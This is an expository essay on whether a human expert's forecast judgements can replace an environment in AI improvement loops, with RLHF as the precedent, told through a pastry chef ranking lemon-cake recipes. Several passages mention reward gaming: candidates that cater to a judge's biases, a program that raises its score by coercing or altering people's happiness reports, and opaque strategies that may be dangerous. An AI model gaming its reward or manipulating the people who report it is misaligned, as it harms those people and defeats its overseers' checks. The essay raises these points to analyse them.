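# Using a human expert in place of an environment that cannot be modelled, and what reinforcement learning from human feedback shows about it

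## Improvement loops and the case for putting an expert in one

An improvement loop is a process that proposes candidates, gets a signal about how good they are, and uses the signal to make the next candidates. The candidates may be computer programs, drug molecules, essays or ways for a robot to grip a cup. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of self-improving AI systems, write one turn of such a loop as

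$$X^{(k+1)} = \mathcal{I}^{(k)}(X^{(k)}; \Phi^{(k)})$$

In an improvement loop, $X$ is the thing being improved, $\Phi$ is the feedback on it, and $\mathcal{I}$ is the "improver", the mechanism that turns feedback into a new version. When a loop has no simulator or automatic test to supply $\Phi$, people propose asking a human expert. They cite reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which helped make chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude usable, as proof that human judgement can supply the feedback instead.

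The best-known improvement loops work on problems where a computer can score the results. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, uses language models to rewrite a piece of code repeatedly while an automatic evaluator scores each version. Google DeepMind (2026) reported that, on a power-grid problem, it raised a neural network's rate of finding feasible solutions from 14% to over 88%. A computer can check whether a solution is feasible, so such a loop can run for as many rounds as the budget allows. According to *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026), these systems can do science only in "domains with evaluators", such as algorithms, proofs and code. Even in those domains, the evaluator takes work to set up. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, reports that subject experts spent many months finding the constraints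 and rewards that steered the system towards valid solutions.

A cake recipe has no evaluator of this kind. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) contrasts an expert who "prejudges a proposed cake recipe" with a person who eats the cake and reports whether it was tasty. Suppose a program is improving a recipe for lemon cake. It writes hundreds of new versions, too many to bake, so a pastry chef reads each one and says which are better.

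### The parts of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) sets out the standard names and symbols for the parts of the problem. The state, $s$, is the situation in which the program has to choose, which here includes the current recipe, the oven and the flour in the cupboard. An action, $a$, is what the program does, such as replacing a third of the butter with yoghurt. The transition is what happens when somebody mixes and bakes the batter. Since the same recipe does not always give the same cake, the transition is a probability, $p(s' \mid s, a)$, of reaching the new state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The reward, $r(s, a, s')$, is a number for how well that went. The policy is the rule or model that chooses an action in each state,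 and training changes it to make the reward as large as possible.

The environment is the part of the real world that determines what happens after an action and how well it turns out. For the recipe program, the environment is a kitchen and the people who eat the cake. The reward depends on the cake, $s'$, as well as on the recipe, so there is no reward to measure until somebody has baked the cake.

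RLHF gets its reward from people, in three steps. First, raters (paid judges, mostly not experts) read a language model's two answers to the same request and say which is better. Each verdict is called a comparison. Next, a separate model, the reward model, learns from many comparisons to predict which answers people will prefer, so it can score new answers without a person. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the language model, now called the policy, to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Christiano and colleagues had shown in 2017 that the approach works for simulated robots and video games, and developers then applied it to text. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, see the main risk in this move to text. The optimisation methods were developed in control engineering, where success can be clearly defined,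 and they stayed much the same when applied to language, where success often has no clear definition.

### Why a loop may have no environment to query

Some fields have no simulator to run. For example, none can predict how a recipe will taste or what students will remember from a lesson at the end of the school year.

In other domains, a trial is possible but slow or expensive. Baking a lemon cake, for example, takes over an hour and uses up the ingredients. The problem is larger in robotics. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) notes that every run on real hardware takes robot time, requires a reset and causes wear. Most self-improvement loops for robot manipulation therefore run in simulation, and the evidence from real hardware comes from eight to thirty evaluation trials per task.

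A trial may also do harm. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) gives the example of a self-driving car, which should not learn to drive by hitting barriers and endangering pedestrians.

These obstacles differ in how many trials they still allow. When trials are merely expensive, the loop can include a few, just as a baker who cannot test four hundred recipes can test six. "The environment cannot be queried" often means that it cannot be queried in every iteration of the loop.

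### The argument

No single text sets out the case for the expert in full. Its parts lie scattered through several literatures, and put together they run like this:

1. An improvement loop needs a signal that ranks its candidates.
2. The environment would give that signal, but the loop cannot query it.
3. An expert carries a picture of the environment that is good enough to rank the candidates.
4. So the loop can query the expert instead.

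The precedent is RLHF, in which human judgments guided the training of systems that hundreds of millions of people find useful, even though nobody could write down a formula for a good answer.

In recent work on self-improving systems, Liu and colleagues list human judgement and signals from the environment as alternative drivers of improvement, and their examples of human judgement are mostly RLHF systems. But they treat the two as complements, and their objection to human feedback is that collecting it repeatedly does not scale. They come close to the argument here but do not claim that a person's verdict contains what the environment would have revealed.

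Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) are more explicit in *Evolution without an Oracle*, where they call the need for an objective, computable score a "fundamental bottleneck" on systems like AlphaEvolve. They replace the score with a judge that is a language model rather than a person, but the reasoning is similar. One model splits the user's instruction into yes-or-no requirements ("Is the chart a scatter plot?"). A second writes candidate solutions, and the judge checks each one against the requirements and explains what is missing. The better half of the candidates become parents of the next round. With four candidates and three rounds, the share of requirements met on DevAI, a set of software-building tasks, rose to 61.9%, against 39.9% for the strongest rival system.

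That result supports less than it seems to. The system renders each candidate before the judge marks it. For a chart task, it runs the program to draw the chart, and it discards candidates that fail to render. In the kitchen, this would mean baking every cake. On two of the four benchmarks, a judge model also gave the final score, so a candidate that merely matched such judges' preferences would look like a success. Zhao and colleagues themselves warn of "exploitative" solutions that cater to the judge's biases.

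A loop that keeps the better candidates needs only a correct ranking, which people find easier to give than exact scores. *Unleashing LLMs in Bayesian Optimization* (2026) reports that experts guiding an automated search for good experiments often find it easier to state a preference than a precise number.

The case for using an expert depends mostly on the claim that the expert understands the environment well enough. *Teaching Social Behavior through Human Reinforcement for Ad hoc Teamwork* (2018) comes close to saying this when it states that a person who watches a program act "has a model of the long-term effect of that behavior", so the person's judgment already takes the future into account. It also acknowledges that these judgments are flawed because people reason imperfectly and get tired.

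The notation shows how much the claim asks of the chef, who sees $s$ and $a$ but never $s'$. To rank recipes as the kitchen would, the chef's verdicts have to follow the average reward over all the cakes that a recipe might produce:

$$\sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\, r(s, a, s')$$

A chef ranks recipes without working out a sum, but to rank them correctly the chef must predict both what the oven will do to the batter and how much people will enjoy the result. A chef with a superb palate but a limited understanding of what yoghurt does to baking powder will sometimes put the wrong recipe first.

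One reason to use an expert is that judging is often easier than doing. Zhang and colleagues point out that a trainer has to judge behaviour accurately but need not be able to produce it. They cite an experiment in which Deep TAMER, a system that learns a video game from a person's approval and disapproval, ended up playing better than its trainers. So a chef who could never have invented a recipe may still recognise it as the best of ten.

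Silver and Sutton object that the expert also sets a ceiling, because a policy trained on prejudgement cannot find strategies that the judge undervalues. If the chef is sure that olive oil has no place in a lemon cake, the chef will reject every olive-oil version, including the one that people would have loved. They call this ceiling impenetrable and conclude that going far beyond existing human knowledge requires rewards from the environment itself. If the goal is the best possible cake, the objection seems right to the extent that the chef never changes their mind. It has less force when the goal is more modest, since a mediocre recipe can improve a good deal before it reaches the limits of a professional's understanding, and many people who want an expert in the loop only want that improvement.

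### Two older versions of the idea

People's choices drove improvement loops long before RLHF. Evolutionary computation keeps a population of candidates, scores each with a fitness function, and breeds the next generation from the high scorers. In interactive evolution, a person replaces the fitness function by looking at the candidates and picking the parents. *Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) traces many such programs for making art back to the biologist Richard Dawkins, who bred simple patterns on a screen in 1986.

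Picbreeder, first described in 2008, is a website where visitors breed pictures. A visitor selects the appealing images from a set, gets a new set descended from them, and publishes the result when satisfied. Secretan and colleagues cite an estimate that one person tires after 10 to 20 generations, which is often too few to reach anything notable. Picbreeder therefore let each visitor continue from a picture that somebody else had published. By 2011 its users had published over 7,000 images from more than 140,000 generations in total, though its makers judged that the method still could not match expert artists.

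Picbreeder shows that human choice can steer a long search. It doesn't test human foresight, because its users were judging finished pictures whose only purpose was to appeal to somebody.

TAMER, which Knox and Stone presented in 2009, resembles the chef more closely. A person watches a program act and presses one key for approval and another for disapproval. The program learns a function $\hat{H}(s, a)$, which estimates how much the trainer would approve of action $a$ in state $s$, and then takes the action with the highest estimate. Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, it doesn't add up future rewards. Knox and Stone justify this with an early form of the claim about the expert's picture. They argue that the trainer can evaluate an action while "considering the long-term effects", so each key press already takes the trainer's forecast into account.

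They tested it on Tetris, where looking ahead matters because a badly placed piece causes trouble many moves later. Nine people trained programs and were told to aim for the highest game score, but the programs themselves never used that score. By the third game, the programs were clearing 65.89 lines per game on average. Rival methods that learned from the game's own score had made almost no progress by then. One genetic algorithm learned nothing in its first 500 games, but after 3,000 games it was clearing 586,103 lines. Most of the trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, saying they did not think they could make the program play any better.

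So human foresight helped the agent learn quickly at first, but performance then levelled off thousands of times below what learning from the game's own score could achieve. Some of that gap may come from TAMER's simple learning method rather than from the trainers, and the experiment cannot separate the two. Knox and Stone concluded that a loop should rely on the person early and then, if it has an environment, use that for fine-tuning. They left for later work the tasks in which a trainer cannot judge promptly because the results come late or the behaviour is partly hidden, a difficulty the chef always has with an unbaked recipe.

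### What the precedent would have to show

A chef who judges a cake recipe by reading it gives a forecast judgement, made before anyone knows how the cake will turn out. Someone who has eaten the cake gives an outcome report. Both are human feedback and could be used to train a reward model, but a person can give an outcome report without understanding how baking works.

RLHF can look like a precedent for either kind of judgement. Silver and Sutton place it with the forecasts. They say RLHF avoided the need for value functions, which are learned estimates of future reward, by "invoking human experts in place of machine-estimated values". If raters have been looking ahead successfully, the chef can too. But a rater who compares two summaries can read both in full and tell which is clearer without predicting anything. The value of medical advice depends on what happens after the patient follows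 it, so the rater has to guess, as the chef does. RLHF has trained models on both sorts of answer, and we cannot tell from its overall success how much came from verdicts that required no prediction. The argument for the expert therefore leaves open what that success shows about a person who must also foresee what a candidate will do.

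## Deciding which parts of the environment the expert replaces

A loop gets several different things from its environment, and an expert who replaces the environment may be able to supply only some of them.

### What a loop gets from an environment

When somebody bakes a new version of the lemon cake, the loop gets both the next state (the cake) and the reward (how much people enjoy it). A person can know about one without knowing about the other. A food chemist might predict how much the cake will rise from the quantities without knowing what people like, and a child can say which cake is nicer without knowing what baking powder does.

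Baking also reveals facts that nobody knew. For example, one brand of yoghurt might be acidic enough to use up the baking powder before the tin reaches the oven. The cake would sink even though the chef had never come across this. The chef's verdict cannot include such a fact, however carefully the chef reads the recipe, because it depends only on the recipe and what the chef already believes.

An expert can also be swayed by things that have no effect on the environment. If the program starts heading its recipes "my grandmother's prize-winning lemon cake", the batter will bake as before, but the chef may judge the ingredients more favourably. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) treats feedback as the product of a person's "cognitive state", which includes beliefs, biases and emotions as well as preferences. The usual methods of learning a reward from feedback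 do not separate these, so anything that changes the person's mood or beliefs can change the learned reward too.

The number of queries also matters, because a simulator can run millions of times but people can't answer millions of questions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), the study that brought RLHF to simulated robots and Atari games, asked people about less than 1% of the program's interactions with its environment, because those interactions are "often radically cheaper" than interactions with humans.

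In the robot experiments that were the founding success of modern RLHF, the simulator ran all the time, so people had to replace only one part of the environment, the reward. Human attention was the scarce resource. In the kitchen, baking is scarcer than the chef's attention, and the point of using the chef is to bake less.

### Three jobs for a person

A person can score behaviour whose consequences are visible, as a diving judge does. They can also predict the consequences and score the predicted result, as the chef does with an unbaked recipe, or experience the consequences and report them, as someone eating the cake does.

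| Job | What the person has to go on | What the person supplies | What has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring visible behaviour | The behaviour and what it led to | The reward | The next state |
| Forecast judgement | The candidate alone | A guess at the next state, and a reward for that guess | Nothing |
| Outcome report | First-hand experience of the result | The reward in one actual case | The next state, so somebody must carry the candidate out |

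The robot experiments used people to score visible behaviour. The policy chose how to move the robot's joints, and a physics simulator calculated where every limb went. A rater then watched two clips of one to two seconds each and picked the better one. The instructions told raters not to predict what would happen next: "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." For a one-legged hopping robot, the rater had to check first how far its centre had moved to the right and then, if the clips were roughly tied, how high the centre was. Someone could do this well without understanding how a one-legged robot keeps its balance. Christiano and colleagues also removed the penalty for large torques (turning forces at the joints) from the standard versions of these tasks, since a rater cannot see torque in a video.

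People who give feedback on chatbots still choose between two items shown side by side, but their job has changed. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how training a language model on such feedback differs from ordinary reinforcement learning. The most important difference here is that there are typically no state transitions. The training process draws a prompt from a dataset, the model writes a response, and the episode ends, usually with a single reward for the whole response. The reward model receives only the prompt and the response, and no information about what happens afterwards.

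A rater comparing two summaries misses very little by judging only the text, but everything that makes medical advice good or bad happens after the episode has ended. The robots had a simulator to work out what came next. Here there is none, so the rater has to predict what will follow from the advice, which requires medical knowledge, even though nobody assigned the rater that task.

Some chatbot answers call for an outcome report instead. *Lecture 8*, which accompanies Lambert's book, describes preferences as "what we reach for when there is no right answer", and gives the examples of which poem is better and which tone is kinder. If the poem is meant for readers like the rater, the rater's reaction is the consequence that matters. One answer can involve all three jobs. When a chatbot writes a cake recipe, a rater can see whether the steps are in order, must forecast whether the cake will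 rise, and can report whether the joke in the introduction was funny, but the comparison records only one click for all three.

Silver and Sutton distinguish forecast judgements, which they call "human prejudgement", from outcome reports. Besides the cake recipe, their examples of prejudgement are an expert judging a health assistant's advice, a tutoring program's teaching or an experiment that a science program suggests. They count a person as part of the program's environment when that person reports how tired they feel after an exercise programme or how bad their headache still is. They compare the program to a dog, which learns entirely from experience even though much of that experience involves people.

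The robot raters do not fit clearly on either side of this line, because they saw the consequences but did not live through them. The line also makes Silver and Sutton's remark that RLHF replaced machine-estimated values with human experts too general. A rater who replaces a value function must forecast. That describes judging medical advice fairly well, but not the robot and Atari work, where raters were told not to forecast. The Atari programs also learned by an "actor-critic" method, which estimates values by machine in the ordinary way.

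### When people look ahead without being asked

In practice, raters do not keep these jobs separate. In Enduro, an Atari racing game in which the player scores by overtaking, Christiano and colleagues found that people tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, which helped the program learn faster. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) examined this habit directly. Its subjects learned the rules of a delivery game and the dollar value of each event, then compared pieces of play. Regret, which measures how far the play fell short of the best possible, predicted their choices better than the reward collected within each piece did. To judge regret, a person has to know where a position could lead. These subjects had just been taught that, so the experiment shows that people use foresight when they have it, but not how good their foresight is in a world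 that nobody has explained to them.

Foresight causes trouble when the training method treats it as a goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives the example of someone choosing between two cars partly by how well each will age. An observer who sees only the choice can't tell how much of it depends on what the buyer enjoys now and how much on what the buyer expects later. Common methods of learning a reward don't separate the two, so the policy may pursue something that people valued only as a means to something else.

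Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose a way to pull goals and beliefs apart. They assume that a person who watches a clip of $T$ steps scores it as

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_E(s_t, a_t) + V_E(s_T)$$

where the subscript $E$ marks numbers that belong to the person judging. The sum is the reward the person saw during the clip. The last term, $V_E(s_T)$, is the further reward the person expects from the state in which the clip ends. In chess, somebody who cares only about winning will often prefer clips in which the opponent's queen falls. A method that ignores the last term will conclude that the person likes capturing queens.

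In their other example, a robot on a grid has to reach some treasure as quickly as possible. One clip shows it moving to the left edge, and another shows it taking a longer path towards the treasure. A person who wrongly thinks that the grid wraps round, so that leaving on the left brings the robot back on the right, will choose the left-edge clip. Marklund and Van Roy prove that fitting the two terms separately recovers the person's real goal even if the beliefs behind $V_E$ are wrong, so a program can discard the mistake about the grid and still aim for the treasure. The proof assumes that some reward function can express the person's goals, and that the person ranks clips exactly as they would rank the futures they imagine following from them.

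Unfortunately, this repair does not work for the pastry chef. An unbaked recipe is like a clip with no steps. The sum is empty and only the chef's expectation remains, so the method has nothing to separate it from. Even a program that learned the chef's tastes perfectly would need a kitchen, or a good model of one, to find out which recipe satisfies them.

### Belief error and scoring error

Write $V(x)$ for the true value of a recipe $x$, which is the average reward over the cakes it might produce:

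$$V(x) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid x)\, r(s')$$

The chef knows neither the real probabilities, $p$, nor the eaters' enjoyment, $r$. The chef has a belief, $b(s' \mid x)$, about which cakes are likely, and a personal way of scoring them, $r_E(s')$:

$$V_E(x) = \sum_{s'} b(s' \mid x)\, r_E(s')$$

Subtracting one from the other, and adding and removing the term $\sum b\,r$ along the way, splits the chef's error in two:

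$$V_E(x) - V(x) = \underbrace{\sum_{s'} \big[b(s' \mid x) - p(s' \mid x)\big]\, r(s')}_{\text{belief error}} + \underbrace{\sum_{s'} b(s' \mid x)\, \big[r_E(s') - r(s')\big]}_{\text{scoring error}}$$

Belief error is what remains if the chef's taste matches that of the eaters exactly. Scoring error comes from valuing the cakes differently from the people who eat them. (When the chef is wrong on both counts, the two mistakes interact, and this way of writing the split puts the interaction under scoring error.)

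Suppose all that matters about two recipes is whether the cake rises. A risen cake is worth 1 and a flat one 0, and the chef agrees with these values, so there is no scoring error. The chef gives recipe A an 80% chance of rising and recipe B a 60% chance, but the true rates are 50% for A and 70% for B.

| | Recipe A | Recipe B | Which looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chef's value, $V_E$ | 0.8 | 0.6 | A, by 0.2 |
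| True value, $V$ | 0.5 | 0.7 | B, by 0.2 |
| Belief error | +0.3 | −0.1 | |

The chef picks recipe A, and would pick it again if asked tomorrow or shown the recipes in the opposite order. The chef would therefore pass a consistency check, even though twenty fewer cakes in every hundred rise with A than with the other recipe.

Asking the same chef more times does not correct the mistaken preference for A, because averaging removes only the random variation in the answers. A less steady chef with the same beliefs might pick A only 55% of the time. The majority of 101 verdicts from that chef would favour A about 84% of the time, and the majority of 1,001 would almost always do so. Results in the kitchen vary too, but they average out to the right answer. If somebody bakes each recipe ten times, B comes out ahead about 76% of the time, with the rest split roughly evenly between ties and wins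 for A. With a hundred bakes of each, B is ahead more than 99% of the time.

Errors harm a ranking only when they differ from one item to another. A chef who overrates every recipe by 0.3 still puts the recipes in the right order. Here the errors differ by 0.4, more than the true gap of 0.2, so the order flips.

That is likely to happen whenever the chef misreads a particular ingredient. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a paper on what people reward in AI responses, describes the lens model from psychology, in which a judge cannot observe an object's qualities directly and infers them from cues. The chef's cues include the ratio of fat to flour and the oven temperature. If the chef gives one of them too much weight, every recipe with that feature gets the same undeserved boost. Asking the chef to explain the verdict may not expose the problem, because people only partly understand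 how they weigh cues, according to the studies the paper reviews.

Now suppose the chef knows the correct rates, 50% and 70%, but dislikes olive oil, which recipe B uses. The people eating the cake would give a risen olive-oil cake the full 1, but the chef gives it 0.6. The chef's value for B is then $0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.42$, which is below A's 0.5, so A wins again, and learning more about ovens would not change the result.

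The two faults need different remedies, and an easy way to tell them apart is to bake a few of the disputed recipes and let the chef taste them. If the chef now prefers the same cakes as the eaters, the forecast was wrong, and the remedy is to bake more of the recipes or use an expert who knows more chemistry. If the chef still ranks the cakes differently from everybody else, the scoring is at fault, and the remedy is a different judge, who may well not be a chef. An expert's training usually improves the forecast but can make the scoring worse. For example, years of professional judging may have taught the chef to prize an even crumb that ordinary eaters never notice.

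The formula assumes, in the chef's favour, that $r_E$ exists before anybody asks. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that in many domains it does not, because people answer questions on which they have no opinion by forming a judgement on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. If so, the scoring error depends partly on how the question is worded.

Outcome reports largely escape belief error, because the eater does not have to predict how the cake will turn out. They can still contain scoring error if the eater has unusual tastes or is being polite. They can also be manipulated, as the essay *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) points out in reply to Silver and Sutton. If people's reports of happiness are part of the reward, a capable enough program can raise its score by forcing people to report more happiness, or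 by altering them so that they do.

### How high the expert's ceiling is

Training produces the ceiling that Silver and Sutton attribute to prejudgement, because a strategy that is better than the judge realises earns a low reward, and training moves the policy away from it. More computing power does not help, since the extra search optimises the same mistaken score. Silver still held a similar view in April 2026, when he said in an interview reported in *The Shape of the Ask* that dependence on human-generated data fundamentally limits large language models.

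They support the argument with the history of physics. A program trained 5,000 years ago to match expert answers might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. Each advance beyond the thinking of the day required experiments. They also point to AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself and discovered strategies that changed how people play both games.

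The physics example is about copying experts, but people can often recognise what they cannot produce, as the Deep TAMER trainers did. Christiano and colleagues designed their method partly for such tasks, and used it to teach the hopping robot a backflip that would have been difficult for a person to demonstrate joint by joint. A judge does not need to know what the best possible answer looks like. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that the chosen answer in a comparison is only better than the alternatives shown, and that a model can learn from the choice even when every answer is wrong. A long series of correct comparisons could therefore lead to a cake that no chef had imagined.

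A little algebra shows where the ceiling really is. Write $e(x) = V_E(x) - V(x)$ for the chef's total error on a recipe. Let $x^*$ be the best recipe the program could write and $x_E$ the one the chef rates highest, which is where a perfect search would end up. Since the chef rates $x_E$ at least as highly as $x^*$,

$$V(x^*) - V(x_E) \le e(x_E) - e(x^*)$$

The left side is the loop's loss from trusting the chef, which can't exceed the difference between the chef's errors on the two recipes. With only recipes A and B to choose from, the limit is 0.4 and the actual loss is 0.2. The chef's skill at inventing or baking cakes isn't in the inequality, so the chef only needs to be able to tell the better recipe from the worse one.

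There is a ceiling, as Silver and Sutton say, but it depends on the size of the expert's mistakes compared with the differences still left between candidates. They are wrong to conclude that such programs "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge". If the chef's error on any recipe is at most 0.1 in either direction, the chef will correctly rank any two recipes whose true values differ by more than 0.2. Early in the search, many pairs differ by more than that, since some recipes are dreadful and others are decent. Later, the remaining recipes are all good and differ by less than the chef can detect, so the chef's rankings become unreliable.

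The reply is weaker for the chef than for the robot. A rater can see whether the robot did a backflip, but a chef given only a list of ingredients has to predict how the cake will turn out, and being able to judge finished cakes does not guarantee being able to do that. Similarly, a physicist in 1700 might have accepted a theory that no one alive could have invented, but only after seeing measurements that it predicted and Newton's did not. In all of Silver and Sutton's own examples, such as health advice and proposed experiments, the expert sees no result. The ceiling may be low in these cases, especially for unfamiliar candidates, which are the ones an improvement loop is meant to find.

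Whether a low ceiling is a defect depends on the task. If the program is limited to what the chef can follow, the bakery misses out on some good cakes. If the program were adjusting people's medication, though, a hospital might want a doctor involved because the doctor would reject a treatment plan that no doctor could understand. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* accepts that effective strategies which people do not understand make a program more capable, but argues that they also make it more dangerous. It contrasts Silver and Sutton with other researchers at Google DeepMind, whose training method, MONA, aims to avoid such strategies. However, the essay considers MONA too limiting and predicts that the most capable systems will need long-term goals of their own.

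## Learning a reward function from an expert's comparisons

Suppose the bakery asks for the chef's verdicts despite the limits of the chef's foresight. The chef can compare a few dozen recipes in an afternoon, while the program writes hundreds, so most recipes will never get a verdict. Preference-based reward learning uses the verdicts the chef gives to predict the missing ones. It follows the three steps of RLHF, with the chef as the rater. The chef picks the better recipe of each pair, a reward model learns from those choices to score recipes, and reinforcement learning trains the program to write recipes with higher scores. The chef then compares some of the new recipes, and the cycle repeats.

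The repetition matters because training changes what the program writes. If every recipe in the first batch used butter, the reward model has learned nothing about olive oil, and its scores for olive-oil cakes are unreliable.

The chef could instead give each recipe a mark out of ten. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because people gave them more consistently than scores. They also had a computer supply perfect comparisons and perfect scores, and trained reward models on each. Comparisons worked much better on robot tasks, probably because the true rewards varied so much in size that they were hard to predict exactly. On Atari games, neither was consistently better.

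### The Bradley-Terry model

Fitting the reward model requires a rule that links numbers to choices. Most systems use one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, which *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) still treats as the common model of human comparisons. If recipe A has reward $r(A)$ and recipe B has reward $r(B)$, the probability that the chef picks A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

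Only the difference between the rewards matters. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player will beat the other. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because raters make slips even when one clip is obviously better. That changes the predictions as follows:

| Reward difference | Predicted preference for the better item | If one answer in ten is random |
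|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 71% |
| 2 | 88% | 84% |
| 3 | 95% | 91% |
| 5 | 99% | 94% |

The adjustment protects the model from careless clicks. Under the plain formula, a person would pick the worse of two items whose rewards differ by 10 only once in about 22,000 tries, so a single slip would push the model strongly towards shrinking a gap it had estimated correctly. With the adjustment, the predicted rate of such slips is one in twenty.

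Training looks for the rewards that make the chef's actual choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimising a loss, summed over all the comparisons:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum \log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$$

Say the chef picks recipe A over recipe B in 73 comparisons out of 100. If the reward model puts A ahead by 1, the average loss is 0.58. A model that puts A ahead by 3 is too confident, and its average loss is 0.86 because the loss is large on each of the 27 comparisons where the chef picked B. A model that gives both recipes the same reward has an average loss of 0.69.

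The rewards also predict comparisons that nobody has made. If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, and B's is 1 higher than C's, the chef should pick A over C 88% of the time. The reward model is usually a neural network that takes the recipe itself as input, so it can score recipes the chef has never seen, though those scores may be inaccurate.

Comparisons cannot determine the zero point of the reward function. Adding 5 to the reward of every recipe leaves the differences between rewards unchanged, so the predictions stay the same. The same holds for video clips, where the model adds up the reward of each step. If two clips each have 20 steps, adding 5 per step raises both totals by 100.

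This becomes a problem when the policy controls how long a task lasts. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* describes a grid on which a program loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, so the best policy goes there as fast as possible. If every step is worth 2 points more, the program gains 1 point per step and does best by never reaching the goal. Comparisons between clips of equal length fit both reward functions equally well. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by removing early endings from their tasks. For example, a robot that fell over received a penalty and carried on.

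If the chef judges whole recipes, the arbitrary constant does no harm. It could do harm if the program earned a reward for each edit and decided when to stop editing.

### The experiments of 2017

Christiano and colleagues ran the full cycle on tasks that already had a reward function, which they hid from the program during training and used afterwards to measure the results. A bakery has no existing reward function to measure results against.

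On eight simulated robot tasks, programs trained with 700 human comparisons performed nearly as well as programs trained on the true reward, although their learning was less stable. Raters took three to five seconds per comparison. One of the researchers did the rating for two of the tasks. Each task had only one run with human feedback, so small differences between the learning curves mean little.

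To measure the effect of human error, the researchers also used a synthetic rater, a computer that always picked the clip with the higher true reward. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as the synthetic ones to equally efficient, depending on the task. With 1,400 synthetic answers, the programs did slightly better than programs given the true reward. The researchers suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it also rewarded behaviour that usually came before a high reward.

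On the Ant task, which uses a four-legged robot, training on human answers worked significantly better than training on synthetic ones. The instructions had told people to prefer an upright robot, which turned out to be a useful hint. So the advantage came at least partly from the people who wrote the instructions, and it does not show that the raters understood walking.

The seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human comparisons for each:

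| Game | Result compared with training on the true reward |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | Synthetic answers matched it or came close, even with 3,300 comparisons |
| Seaquest | Synthetic answers came close in the end, but more slowly |
| Qbert | Synthetic answers came close in the end; with human answers, the program never beat the first level |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | The program improved a lot but synthetic answers never matched the true reward |
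| Enduro | Human answers beat it |

On most games, training with human answers worked about as well as training with the same number of synthetic answers, or slightly worse. The researchers think it failed on Qbert because short clips of the game are confusing to watch. In Enduro, the raters' habit of rewarding progress helped because a program that moves at random rarely overtakes another car, so the true reward gives it little to learn from.

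They then tried behaviours for which no reward function existed, and did the rating themselves. A one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, collected in less than an hour. Another robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an Enduro driver learned to stay level with other cars from about 1,300. The only evidence of success was that the behaviour looked right on video, which is enough to judge a backflip.

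The researchers also tested collecting all the comparisons at the start. In Pong, the resulting program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The synthetic rater used in this test made no mistakes, so the failure came from the timing of the questions. As the program improved, it reached situations that the early clips did not cover, and the reward model had captured only part of what made play good.

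The researchers trained three reward models and asked people about the clips on which the models disagreed most. On some tasks, this worked worse than picking clips at random.

A simulator supplied every transition in these experiments, so they give no evidence that people can do so, which is the harder half of the chef's job. An Atari run lasted 50 million timesteps, or about 9,000 for every human comparison. The computing for a run cost about $25, compared with about $36 for 5,000 human answers at the US minimum wage.

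Robotics still relies on simulators in this way. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of robots that work alongside people. Several of the teams trained the robot by trial and error in simulation, or on synthetic feedback, before asking people to refine its behaviour.

### When comparisons are as good as rewards

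A comparison carries less information than a number, so learning from comparisons ought to be harder. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove that under certain assumptions it is hardly harder at all. They do it by placing a piece of software between an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and the person. In terms of the kitchen, it works like this:

1. Keep one recipe as a fixed yardstick, such as the bakery's current lemon cake.
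2. Keep a set of all the reward functions that fit the chef's answers so far.
3. When the algorithm needs a reward for a new recipe, check whether the functions in the set roughly agree on how much better or worse it is than the yardstick. If they do, return that number without asking the chef.
4. If they disagree, ask the chef to compare the new recipe with the yardstick many times, and convert the share of wins into a reward. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 73% wins means a reward 1 above the yardstick, and 88% means 2 above.
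5. Remove the functions that no longer fit.

The learning algorithm then finds a nearly optimal policy with as many trials in the environment as it would need if it saw the true rewards. The number of comparisons grows at most roughly as

$$\frac{d^2}{\alpha^2 g^2}$$

Here $d$ measures how complicated the possible reward functions are, $\alpha$ is the smallest slope of the curve that turns reward differences into choice probabilities, and $g$ is how much error in the rewards the algorithm can tolerate. The number of trials does not appear, so ten times as many simulator runs do not require ten times as many answers.

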